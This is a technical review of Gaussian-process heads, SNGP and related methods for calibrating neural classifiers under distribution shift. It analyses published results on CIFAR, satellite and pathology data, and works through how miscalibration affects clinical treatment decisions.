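Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, put an SVGP head on convolutional encoders and trained the two together. On handwritten digits, RBF and linear kernels gave similar error rates, but the RBF kernel gave a better log-likelihood, possibly because its errors were less confident. On CIFAR-10, joint training from random weights failed, so the researchers first trained an ordinary 40-layer network and then replaced its final layer with the GP. This hybrid generally had slightly better accuracy and log-likelihood than the ordinary network.

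In new domains, the hybrids' log-likelihood fell less than that of ordinary networks, and their class probabilities were less certain. Bradshaw and colleagues also tested digits altered to mislead a small ordinary network. The hybrid did better than that network but only about as well as a deeper ordinary one. As the alterations grew, the hybrid's predictions approached equal probabilities for all classes.

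However, a model can show a smaller fall in log-likelihood, or a smaller rise in ECE, just because its confidence is low on all inputs. If a two-class model's accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its NLL rises by 0.66 if its confidence stays at 0.9, but by only 0.12 if its confidence stays at 0.6.

This concern is realistic. *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (Tran, Bonilla and colleagues, 2018) found the same type of hybrid underconfident on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images. It also found that another deep kernel method was overconfident, as was a GP whose kernel compares small image patches without a separate encoder. A GP head therefore did not ensure calibration even without distribution shift.

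### Dropout as a remedy

Tran and colleagues responded by averaging over encoders as well as over functions of the features. They approximated the GP with a layer of random projections and ReLUs, followed by a linear layer with a Gaussian prior on its weights. They applied Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.5 to both the convolutional filters and the final weights, so each pass through the model used a different random encoder and head.

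This model had a lower error rate, NLL, ECE and Brier score than the earlier hybrids. But a convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout and no GP did about as well, and ordinary networks recalibrated on held-out data sometimes had a lower ECE. Adding dropout to the encoder of Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid also improved its calibration. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from dropout, and the researchers conclude that GPs cannot correct the miscalibration of convolutional networks.

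Bradshaw and colleagues also trained the models on digits and tested them on pictures of letters. Their hybrid was very uncertain about the letters when it had a shallow encoder. With a deeper encoder, it confidently classified many of them as digits, although its head was still a GP with a distance-based kernel.

### Feature collapse

A deeper encoder could produce this result by discarding the differences between letters and digits, which researchers call feature collapse. The usual loss trains the encoder to separate the known classes and does nothing to preserve other differences. An encoder trained on cats and dogs may therefore give a fox almost the same features as a dog.

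Suppose a fox is five lengthscales from the nearest dog in a space that retains all the visible differences between them, so their RBF correlation is about 0.000004. If the encoder shrinks the distance to 0.2 lengthscales, the correlation rises to 0.98, and the GP head gives the fox nearly the same latent mean and variance as the dog. Changing the kernel or computing the posterior more accurately cannot restore a difference that is missing from the features.

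*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with points in a plane. A GP on the raw coordinates was uncertain everywhere far from the training data. A GP head on an unconstrained 12-layer network was uncertain mainly near the boundary between the classes and remained confident about distant points elsewhere. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had the same fault.

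They argue for caution about distant points by considering the worst possible outcome. With two classes, a model that gives one of them probability p can have a squared error as large as the greater of p² and (1 − p)². This maximum is smallest at p = 0.5. The researchers prove that equal probabilities are also the safest choice with more classes and for a broad family of proper scoring rules. The proof bounds the worst-case loss but does not guarantee calibration.

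### How SNGP works

Liu and colleagues proposed the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to prevent feature collapse. SNGP limits how far the encoder can shrink or stretch distances, then puts an approximate GP with an RBF kernel on the features. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) later gave an extended account.

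The method relies on residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose that for any two inputs, the corrections differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. A block can then shrink that distance by a factor of 1 − α at most, and stretch it by 1 + α at most. After m such blocks,

(1 − α)^m ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^m ‖x − x′‖.

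With ten blocks and α = 0.1, distances can shrink to 0.35 of their original size or grow by a factor of 2.6. With α = 0.5, they can shrink to 0.001 of their original size or grow by a factor of 58, which hardly rules out collapse. The guarantee is therefore useful only if each block changes its input very little, which restricts what the network can learn.

SNGP controls α through the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. At every training step, the algorithm estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit c, scales the matrix down until the norm equals c. Practitioners choose c on validation data. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues recommend a relaxed limit, because one that is too strict pushes the network towards copying its input. Even a strict limit cannot preserve distances exactly when there are fewer features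 than pixels. If the limit allows α above 1, the lower bound no longer applies.

Another difficulty is that the method starts from pixel-space distances between images, which the white-line example showed to be unreliable. A good encoder should map the two line images close together and keep the fox and the dog apart. Spectral normalisation limits distortion equally in all directions, so training still has to determine which distances shrink.

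The GP head approximates the RBF kernel with random Fourier features. It turns the encoder's output into D numbers (1,024 in the experiments) through

φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(W h(x) + b).

The entries of W are random draws from a standard Gaussian, and those of b are random angles between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed during training. Multiplying two such cosines and averaging over the random angle leaves cos(w · (h(x) − h(x′))), where w is a row of W. Averaging this over the Gaussian draws gives

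φ(x) · φ(x′) ≈ exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2),

which is an RBF kernel with a lengthscale of 1. With 1,024 features, the random error in a kernel value is at most about 0.03, so the values for a distant input scatter around zero instead of vanishing.

Each class's latent function is now φ(x) · β, a linear function with 1,024 weights. Gradient descent trains β together with the encoder, using the cross-entropy loss and a penalty that corresponds to a Gaussian prior on β. Laplace's approximation then supplies a Gaussian posterior for β. With two classes, its covariance matrix C satisfies

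C⁻¹ = I + Σ p_i (1 − p_i) φ(x_i) φ(x_i)ᵀ,

where p_i is the predicted probability for training case i. One pass through the data is enough to calculate the sum, and the matrix has the same size however many cases there are. The latent variance at a new input is v = φ(x)ᵀ C φ(x), which is small if many training cases have similar features. A training case with p_i = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25 in the sum, but one with p_i = 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01. A network that is almost certain of its training labels therefore leaves more variance than the number of cases would suggest.

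To make a prediction, the 2022 version divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8), the same divisor as in an ordinary GP classifier, and then applies the softmax. It also multiplies the kernel by a constant amplitude, chosen to minimize NLL on held-out familiar data. A larger amplitude raises the variance for every input, so it works much like a fitted temperature.

### SNGP on corrupted photographs

Liu and colleagues tested the 2022 version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a wide 28-layer residual network, repeating each experiment ten times. The corrupted results are averages over the standard set of distortions:

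| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE: clean / corrupted | CIFAR-100 ECE: clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 / 0.153 | 0.107 / 0.258 |
| GP head without spectral normalisation | 0.017 / 0.100 | 0.034 / 0.059 |
| SNGP | 0.017 / 0.099 | 0.030 / 0.060 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.011 / 0.092 | 0.041 / 0.146 |
| Ensemble of SNGP networks | 0.009 / 0.042 | 0.028 / 0.064 |

A single SNGP network nearly matched the ensemble's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and had a much lower ECE on CIFAR-100. It was less accurate than the ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, at 55.3% against 57.6%, but much faster. In the 2020 tests, SNGP took 6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 4 for an ordinary network and 38 for an ensemble of ten.

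The GP head's ECE values here were about as good without spectral normalisation. In the 2020 paper, spectral normalisation had seemed essential. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the GP head had an ECE of 0.175 alone and 0.090 with spectral normalisation, compared with 0.153 for the ordinary network. The formulas in that paper contain no fitted amplitude, so its GP head may have lacked any equivalent of a temperature, which could explain why it did so badly alone.

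This makes the missing comparison with temperature scaling important, because SNGP had a constant fitted to held-out data and the ordinary network in the table did not. A crude calculation for CIFAR-100 gives an idea of how much such a constant could achieve. If the ordinary network was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was 0.91 on clean images and 0.81 on corrupted ones. If every prediction also had this mean confidence and divided the rest equally among the other 99 classes, a temperature of 1.15 would match confidence to accuracy on clean images and lower confidence on corrupted ones to about 0.65. That would leave a gap of about 0.10 between confidence and accuracy on corrupted images, compared with an ECE of 0.258 for the ordinary network and 0.060 for SNGP. On these assumptions, temperature scaling could provide most of SNGP's advantage over the ordinary network without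 any measure of distance.

The results outside photography give more support to spectral normalisation. On requests to a chatbot, some of them outside the topics it covered, ECE was 0.024 for an ordinary language network, 0.075 with a GP head alone, and 0.014 with SNGP. For classifying familiar kinds of bacteria by their DNA, the corresponding values were 0.049, 0.041 and 0.019. When the test data included unfamiliar kinds, the chance that a random unfamiliar sequence got a lower confidence than a random familiar one was only 0.67 with SNGP, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary network.

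Altered training images may help more than a GP head where suitable ones are available. AugMix, a training method that mixes several harmless alterations of each image, gave an ordinary network an ECE of 0.035 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. SNGP without AugMix had an ECE of 0.099, and combining the two gave 0.026. The GP head mattered more on CIFAR-100, where adding SNGP to AugMix lowered ECE from 0.131 to 0.064.

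Combining methods can also make a model underconfident. Adding Monte Carlo dropout to SNGP raised its ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images from 0.030 to 0.128, probably because both methods lower confidence.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues kept their 16 encoders frozen, so training the GP head could not change the features. Their four classification datasets had between 10 and 45 classes. They first tried an SVGP head with a Matérn kernel, but its fits were unstable for several encoders. Switching to a linear kernel and tuning more carefully made the fits stable and kept accuracy close to that of the ordinary linear head. But the linear kernel lacks the main advantage of an RBF or Matérn kernel, which is high uncertainty far from the data.

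The GP head roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but raised it to about 0.108 on clean images. To judge whether the head responded to the clouds or was simply less confident everywhere, we can estimate its mean confidence from the averages over all encoders. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 0.15 and the ordinary head's ECE was about 0.50, nearly all of it overconfidence. The ordinary head's mean confidence was therefore about 0.65, and halving the error gives about 0.40 for the GP head. On clean images, accuracy was 0.84. If the GP head's error there was underconfidence, which seems likely, its mean confidence was about 0.73.

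By the same crude calculation as for SNGP, now with ten classes, softening the ordinary head with a temperature of 1.21 would lower its confidence on clean images from 0.84 to 0.73, matching the GP head. Under the heaviest cloud, the same temperature would lower it from 0.65 to about 0.53. A general reduction in confidence would then account for roughly half of the GP head's improvement, and the other half could be a response to the clouds. These are averages over very different encoders and datasets, so only a direct test with a softened head could confirm the split.

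The encoders may limit what any head can detect. Lehmann and colleagues measured how similar the arrangement of the features was before and after corruption, on a scale where 1 means identical apart from rotation and rescaling. The average similarity was 0.82 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those pretrained on everyday photographs. Encoders whose features changed less tended to have larger increases in ECE with the ordinary head.

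This resembles feature collapse, since a head cannot respond to a change that barely affects the features. But the evidence is only correlational, and the two groups of encoders also differed in architecture and size. Panopticon, a satellite encoder, produced the fewest confident errors of this kind even though its features changed little.

### Gaussian processes inside a transformer

A GP can also replace a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an input. Each part, such as a small patch of an image, has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. An attention layer compares each query with all the keys and uses the similarities to form a weighted average of the values. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, treat this as GP regression. The keys K serve as training inputs, the values V as noisy observations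 and the queries Q as test inputs, so the output of the layer is the posterior mean

k(Q, K) (k(K, K) + σ²I)⁻¹ V.

The regression also gives a variance for each patch. The model samples outputs with this mean and variance and passes them to the next layer, which does the same, so uncertainty in one layer affects the later ones. The exact calculation takes time cubic in the number of patches, which random Fourier features reduce to linear.

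The training inputs of this GP are the patches of the image being classified, not the images in the training set. Its variance therefore shows how a patch relates to the rest of the image, and does not directly measure how unfamiliar the image is. The variance could still help with local noise. When Mahfoozi and colleagues added noise to 12 of the 256 patches in a picture of a bird, the variance rose mainly around those patches.

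They trained small transformers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. An earlier version of GP attention, which uses inducing points, was among the baselines:

| Model | Clean: accuracy / ECE | Severity 3: accuracy / ECE | Severity 5: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.715 / 0.065 | 0.605 / 0.131 | 0.503 / 0.209 |
| SNGP | 0.727 / 0.063 | 0.613 / 0.132 | 0.508 / 0.207 |
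| GP attention with inducing points | 0.665 / 0.025 | 0.530 / 0.104 | 0.441 / 0.161 |
| GP attention with random features | 0.759 / 0.046 | 0.620 / 0.094 | 0.514 / 0.160 |

The random-feature model had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE on corrupted images. Assuming all the models were overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell by 0.13 and its accuracy by 0.25 between clean images and the highest severity, compared with 0.07 and 0.21 for the ordinary transformer. The random-feature model's confidence thus seems to have responded more to the corruption, but it still fell only about half as much as its accuracy.

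The corruption test includes neither temperature scaling nor a deep ensemble. On clean images, temperature scaling reduced the ordinary transformer's ECE only from 0.065 to 0.062. SNGP's ECE was almost the same as the ordinary transformer's at every corruption severity, whereas SNGP had a large advantage with wide residual networks. The benefit of a GP head evidently depends on the network beneath it. All these transformers were also far less accurate on clean images than the residual networks, whose accuracy was about 96%.

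### Correcting a finished network

A GP can also correct the probabilities of an already trained network. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel, 2020) fits a latent function with a GP prior to held-out cases and applies it to each logit before the softmax. The prior mean leaves the logits unchanged, so the correction departs from the original network only where the held-out data give evidence for a change. Unlike a single temperature, this function can lower confidence in one range and raise it in another. But it depends only on the logits, so a clear image and a blurred one with the same logits get the same correction. The method therefore shares temperature scaling's weakness under shift.

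*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) also gives the GP the original input. The GP predicts the network's correctness (1 or 0) minus its confidence. Adding this prediction to the confidence gives a corrected score, and a low score indicates a likely error. For example, if the network had a confidence of 0.9 on similar cases but was right only 70% of the time, the GP would predict about −0.2, and the corrected score would be about 0.7.

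Because the kernel compares the original inputs as well as the network's outputs, the GP's variance can rise for an unfamiliar case even if the encoder gives it nearly the same features as familiar ones. For images, this brings back the problem that pixel distances are a poor measure of similarity. The method is better suited to tables with a few well-chosen laboratory values, where distances between patients are more meaningful.

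## What miscalibration costs in medicine, and what hospital data show

A calibration error harms a patient only if it changes a decision. The harm then depends on how far the patient's true risk is from the risk level at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

### From probabilities to treatment decisions

Suppose a doctor can either treat a patient or do nothing. Treating a healthy patient costs C_FP, which may include side effects and worry as well as money. Leaving an ill patient untreated costs C_FN. If the probability of illness is p, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treatment is the cheaper option when

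p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

A patient with a true risk of 0.15 should therefore get treatment. If a false alarm carries a loss of one unit, the expected loss is 0.85 units with treatment and 1.35 without. If the classifier reports a risk of 0.05, a doctor who trusts it won't treat the patient, so the calibration error adds 0.50 units of expected loss. In general, a wrong decision adds (C_FP + C_FN) times the distance between the true risk and the threshold, here 10 × 0.05.

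An error changes the treatment decision only if it moves the reported risk across the threshold. If the true risk is 0.60 and the classifier reports 0.95, the error is more than three times as large as in the first example, but the doctor treats the patient either way. ECE depends on the size of the errors but not on the threshold, so a lower ECE does not guarantee better decisions.

Predictions that are too close to 0.5 can also lead to worse treatment decisions. A patient with a true risk of 0.02 is best left untreated, at an expected cost of 0.18. If a classifier reports 0.15 instead, the doctor treats the patient, and the expected cost rises to 0.98. If a GP classifier returns 0.5 for patients far from its training data, the doctor would treat all of them with a threshold of 0.1 and none with a threshold of 0.8.

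### Why good ranking is not enough

A classifier can rank patients well and still lead to the wrong treatment. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 700 have a true risk of 0.02, 200 have a risk of 0.15 and 100 have a risk of 0.50. A classifier that divides every risk by three reports about 0.007, 0.05 and 0.17. Dividing by three does not change the order, so this classifier ranks patients as well as a calibrated one. But a doctor who treats patients with a reported risk above 0.1 will treat only the 100 at highest risk. The 200 patients with a true risk of 0.15 go untreated, although about 30 of them are ill.

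Clinical researchers often measure the consequences by net benefit. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, give the formula

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of ill patients above the threshold t, FP is the number of healthy patients above it, and N is the total. The factor t/(1 − t) is the cost of a false alarm relative to that of a missed case, which is one ninth when t = 0.1. In the example, the calibrated classifier has a net benefit of 0.080 − 0.220/9 = 0.056, and the other has 0.050 − 0.050/9 = 0.044. The difference is worth about 11 more correctly treated patients per 1,000.

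In *Calibration: The Achilles Heel of Predictive Analytics* (2019), Ben Van Calster and colleagues make the clinical case for reporting calibration. In one example, they compare two British models of cardiovascular risk. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20% predicted risk over ten years, doctors using the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while those using the second would select 206. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, lists both calibration and ranking ability as performance measures.

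According to *SCALE* (2026), studies of pathology foundation models almost never report calibration. All eight models tested in that paper had markedly higher calibration error on images that pathologists disagreed about.

Recent clinical studies that do report calibration include examples of miscalibration. *Development and external validation of a machine learning model* tested a neural network that predicts gangrenous cholecystitis, a severe inflammation of the gallbladder, on 90 patients from an external cohort. Its AUROC was good, at 0.867, but its calibration intercept was −0.995, so a predicted risk of 0.50 corresponded to an actual risk of about 0.27 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.39).

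*MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* compared four models that distinguish early womb cancer from a precancerous condition. Their calibration slopes were close to 1 on the training data, between 0.67 and 0.91 on internal test data, and between 0.13 and 0.84 in external validation. All four models' predictions were therefore too extreme for the external patients.

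### Passing uncertain cases to a clinician

In selective prediction, the model classifies only the cases where its uncertainty is low and passes the rest to a clinician. Coverage is the share of cases it classifies. If its confidence is calibrated, at least 90% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or higher are correct on average.

Referring the least certain cases to a doctor works badly when the classifier's errors are confident. Suppose a classifier gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong and refers the 300 it is least certain about. If those 300 include 150 of the errors, the classifier is right on 93% of the remaining 700. If its errors are as confident as its correct predictions, the 300 include only about 60 errors. About 140 errors then remain in the other 700 images, so the classifier is still right on only 80% of them, although the doctor reviews just as many images.

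Temperature scaling cannot fix this for a two-class network at a fixed coverage, because the same 300 images remain the least certain. A GP classifier may have an advantage, because its latent variance differs between inputs and can change how the images rank by certainty.

*Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) warns that selection by confidence can fail when a model's confident predictions are poorly calibrated, although the strategy worked well in its tests without a shift. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues found many confident errors under shift. They trained ensembles of five networks to recognise abnormal findings in images of the digestive tract. One test used a random split of the images. For the other, they trained on 837 images with the most common resolution and tested on 5,909 images with other resolutions. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which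 is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5:

| Test images | AUROC | ECE | Share of abnormal images recognised | Mean entropy: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.994 | 0.015 | 0.945 | 0.095 / 0.509 |
| Other resolutions | 0.723 | 0.172 | 0.417 | 0.290 / 0.406 |

The shift made correct predictions less certain and wrong ones more certain, so entropy became much worse at separating them. Keeping only the quarter of shifted images with the most certain predictions raised accuracy from 0.683 to 0.852. But the ensemble still missed 39% of the abnormal images in that quarter, and a doctor would have had to review the other three quarters.

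Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues then fitted a temperature to labelled images from the shifted set. This lowered ECE from 0.172 to about 0.04 but left AUROC unchanged, so the probabilities were better calibrated but no better at distinguishing normal from abnormal images. The small training set may explain part of the poor performance, since the random split did not restrict training to one resolution.

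Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, tested whether uncertainty reveals errors at a new hospital. They trained five networks to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using images from the Netherlands, and tested them on images from Sweden. The last two columns give the chance that a random wrong prediction was more uncertain than a random correct one:

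| Test images | Accuracy | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.914 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Swedish, all | 0.918 | 0.779 | 0.791 |
| Swedish, ductal cancer | 0.939 | 0.829 | 0.842 |
| Swedish, lobular cancer | 0.823 | 0.663 | 0.678 |

Lobular cancer is rarer and harder to recognise than ductal cancer. The networks made the most errors on it, and their uncertainty estimates were also least useful for detecting those errors. The ensemble improved on a single network by at most 0.02, and Monte Carlo dropout did worse than a single network. The study did not measure ECE or test a GP.

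An uncertainty limit chosen before deployment can also stop working. In *Generalising uncertainty improves accuracy and safety of deep learning analytics*, MacDonald, Foley and colleagues (2023) predicted where a cancer had begun from its gene activity. They trained on 8,202 tumour samples of 32 types, then tested on samples from other sources, many of them from cancers that had spread. Accuracy fell from about 97% on familiar data to between 80% and 82% on new data from the same cancer types.

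On these new samples, ECE was 16% for an ordinary network, and 5% for both an ensemble and a single network with Monte Carlo dropout and spectral normalisation. All the models had the same validation loss, and their calibration errors on familiar data did not differ significantly. Differences in confidence on familiar data are therefore less likely to explain the gap here than in most of the earlier comparisons. But the study included no temperature-scaled network, and none of the models tested on patients used a GP.

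MacDonald and colleagues also chose uncertainty limits that gave 97.5% to 99% accuracy on familiar data. With these limits, accuracy on the new data, which included cancer types absent from training, was lower by an average of 9.2% for the ordinary network and 4.3% for the single network with dropout and spectral normalisation. All four models classified all 40 samples of acral melanoma, one of the absent types, as the common form of skin melanoma, and their median uncertainty was lower for this type than for any other absent type. The mistake is biologically understandable, but an uncertainty limit would not have caught it.

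### A GP classifier at an unfamiliar hospital

Zheng and colleagues ran the most direct test of a GP classifier on hospital data, using it to recognise tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node images. The patches came from CAMELYON17-WILDS, a public dataset from five hospitals. They trained on about 302,000 patches from three hospitals and tested on about 85,000 from another. Phikon, an encoder pretrained on about 40 million pathology images, turned each patch into 768 features, which the team reduced to 512.

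They gave the GP an RBF kernel and approximated its kernel matrix K by LLᵀ, where L has one column for each of 200 selected training patches. The latent values of all the training patches, f = Lν, then depend on only the 200 entries of ν, which have independent standard Gaussian priors. They used HMC to draw 1,000 samples of ν from the posterior. For each sample, the classifier predicted a new patch's latent value from the values at the 200 selected patches, added a random draw for the remaining uncertainty, and applied the sigmoid. It then averaged the resulting probabilities.

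SVGP and a small neural network used the same features. A U-Net, which is a convolutional network common in medical imaging, and a vision transformer learned from the raw patches. The results at the unfamiliar hospital were as follows:

| Classifier | ECE | NLL | AUROC | Accuracy | Share of tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP with HMC | 0.021 | 0.183 | 0.992 | 0.973 | 0.031 |
| SVGP | 0.173 | 0.323 | 0.994 | 0.848 | 0.304 |
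| Small network, same features | 0.189 | 1.402 | 0.956 | 0.811 | 0.377 |
| U-Net | 0.092 | 0.505 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.217 |
| Vision transformer | 0.387 | 2.078 | 0.651 | 0.548 | 0.798 |

On PCam, a similar dataset used to test the models without a hospital shift, the GP with HMC also had the lowest ECE, but by a smaller margin. Its ECE was 0.049, compared with 0.059 for the U-Net, 0.087 for SVGP and 0.116 for the small network. The GP with HMC took about 22 minutes to run and SVGP took about 5, not counting the time to compute the features.

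The GP with HMC made few errors at the unfamiliar hospital, but some of them must have been very confident. Its NLL was 0.183, but giving every prediction a confidence of 0.973, the model's actual accuracy, would have produced a better NLL of 0.124. Its NLL, ECE and Brier score imply that, in the cases it got wrong, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave the true class was about 0.01 or less. For SVGP, the geometric mean was at least 0.12. The remaining errors of the GP with HMC would therefore be hard to catch with selective prediction.

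### How much of the gap is a correctable offset

SVGP ranked the patches slightly better than the GP with HMC but missed ten times as many tumour patches. Roschewitz and colleagues report that the two classes in this dataset are balanced. If half of the test patches contain tumour, missing 30.4% of them produces an error rate of 15.2%, which is SVGP's entire error rate, so SVGP misclassified almost no healthy patches. The same calculation for the small network gives 18.9%, which is also its entire error rate.

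Both classifiers seem to have systematically underestimated tumour probabilities at the new hospital. Adding one constant to every latent value, or lowering the decision threshold, could correct much of this. If the scores in each class followed Gaussian curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.994 would allow an accuracy of about 0.96 at the best threshold, close to the 0.973 of the GP with HMC. The small network would reach only about 0.89, so it also ranked cases less well.

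The share of missed tumours in the table is based on a threshold of 0.5, which is appropriate only if a missed tumour and a false alarm are equally harmful. With a threshold of 0.1, SVGP would miss fewer tumour patches, but its probabilities would still be wrong, and a doctor who relied on them would underestimate the risk.

Temperature scaling could not supply the missing constant, because it leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Estimating the constant would require some labelled patches from the new hospital, or at least knowledge of how common tumour patches are there. The GP with HMC needed neither, which is a practical advantage if the result holds at other hospitals.

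### Whether HMC explains the result

Zheng and colleagues suggest that SVGP did worse because variational inference can underestimate the posterior variance. This can explain only a small part of the gap. In the GP with HMC, they fixed the output scale at 1, so the latent variance can never exceed 1. At a variance of 1, the averaging formula for GP classifiers divides the latent mean by 1.18, which lowers a probability of 0.95 only to 0.92. Averaging also leaves the predicted class unchanged when the posterior is close to Gaussian. The large difference in missed tumours must therefore come mainly from the latent means.

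Several choices could have changed those means. SVGP learned its kernel settings and the positions of 512 inducing points during training. The GP with HMC had a fixed output scale, a lengthscale equal to the typical distance between training patches, and 200 training patches in place of learned inducing points. The researchers acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate the effect of HMC. Running SVGP with the same kernel settings would help isolate it, and replacing the HMC samples with the single most probable ν would show how much the averaging contributes.

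The tuning experiments also give little support to the idea that more exact inference explains the low ECE. As the rank of the kernel approximation increased from 100 to 500, its error fell from 14.2% to 6.7%, but ECE rose from 0.045 to 0.053. This increase is about twice ECE's standard deviation of 0.004 across five runs on the full PCam data. The researchers report only one result for each rank, so this is limited evidence that a more exact approximation harms calibration, and no evidence that it helps.

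The result at the unfamiliar hospital is also less certain than its standard deviation of 0.001 suggests. That figure comes from running the algorithm five times on the same data, so it does not measure variation between patients or hospitals. According to *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the dataset contains only 50 slides, 20 of them from the two hospitals outside the training set. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so 85,000 patches provide far fewer than 85,000 independent observations.

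The choice of hospital can also matter. An ordinary classifier in the same paper had an accuracy of 0.966 on new patches from the training hospitals, but 0.787 and 0.673 at the other two. Zheng and colleagues report test results for only one of those two. They also give no results for new patches from the training hospitals, so it is unclear how much the shift changed each model's calibration. They ran the neural networks only once.

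### Stronger baselines for pathology

The comparison includes neither a temperature-scaled network nor an ensemble. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained logistic regressions on features from eight pretrained encoders, using 14,000 patches from one of the same five hospitals at a time, and tested them at each of the others. The average AUROC of the eight encoders ranged from 0.885 to 0.996. A simple linear classifier on good pathology features can therefore rank patches from a new hospital about as well as the GP classifiers did.

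A temperature fitted at the training hospital made ECE worse at the new hospital in only 16% of Koyun's tests. In a separate set of tests, the new data came from a different task with a different definition of the positive class. AUROC in those tests was close to 0.5, and the temperature made ECE worse in 61% of them.

More labelled data from the original source improved calibration only when the classifier transferred well. Adding such data raised ECE in 86 to 88% of the combinations of encoder and data source where AUROC on the new data was below about 0.85, but in at most 8% of those where it was higher. For one encoder trained on polyps and tested on lymph nodes, ECE rose from 0.225 with 1% of the training labels to 0.439 with all of them. The extra labels evidently made the classifier more confident in a rule that did not apply to the new images.

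Koyun's results also show how much calibration can depend on a training choice, in this case the strength of the penalty that keeps the weights small. When he varied it on three other datasets, the encoders' AUROC ranking stayed similar to the one at the standard setting (average rank correlation 0.82), but their ECE ranking had almost no relation to the ECE ranking at that setting (0.02). Zheng and colleagues used one penalty strength for their small network, so its ECE of 0.189 is weak evidence of how well calibrated networks on Phikon features can be.

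Temperature scaling has been less useful in some other cross-hospital tests. In *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026), a temperature fitted to the original data lowered the ECE of convolutional networks from 0.281 to 0.247 at one external centre and from 0.235 to 0.210 at another. For vision transformers, it lowered ECE from 0.138 to 0.125 and from 0.191 to 0.170. The paper's proposed classifier had ECEs of 0.027 and 0.037 at these centres before any correction.

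To improve calibration without data from the new hospital, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of unrelated textures to the images used to fit the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary calibration images. This made single networks better calibrated under shift, including in pathology, but sometimes worse calibrated on familiar images. Ensembles did better without the textures, and fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift than fitting one to the average. A network corrected in one of these ways would be a much stronger baseline for the GP with HMC than the single uncorrected networks in the comparison.

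### Other clinical tests of Gaussian processes

Earlier medical studies found little benefit from GPs. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies published between 2016 and 2021, two of which used a GP to detect diabetic eye disease. In one, Monte Carlo dropout gave higher accuracy than the GP after the most uncertain cases had been referred to a clinician. In the other, the GP's standard deviation was similar for correct and false alarms, so it was of little use for deciding which alarms to check.

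Two newer studies tested SNGP, which combines a GP head with spectral normalisation. In *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to distinguish two types of lung cancer in tissue images. On patients from the training source, SNGP had an accuracy of 0.875, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was also 7.2% higher on an external dataset.

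Zhang and colleagues then added conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes instead of a single one. It uses labelled cases to choose how large the sets must be to contain the true class with a given probability. If the set contains both cancer types, the system refers the patient to a pathologist. With a target probability of 95%, the full system referred about 15 patients and reduced misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4.

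The GP head was only one part of that system, which also removed ambiguous regions from the images. The ordinary network and one with Monte Carlo dropout also reached the target once the researchers added conformal prediction. SNGP's advantage was that it gave more definite answers, 31% more than the dropout network at the level of small image regions. The conformal guarantee requires new patients to come from the same distribution as the labelled cases, so using it at another hospital would normally require labelled cases from there.

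Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, tested whether SNGP can distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They trained it on images of blood cells, then tested it on other blood-cell images and on images of the brain, bowel and heart. With SNGP, a random unfamiliar image had a probability of 0.97 to 1.00 of receiving lower confidence than a random familiar one, compared with 0.39 to 0.96 for an ordinary network.

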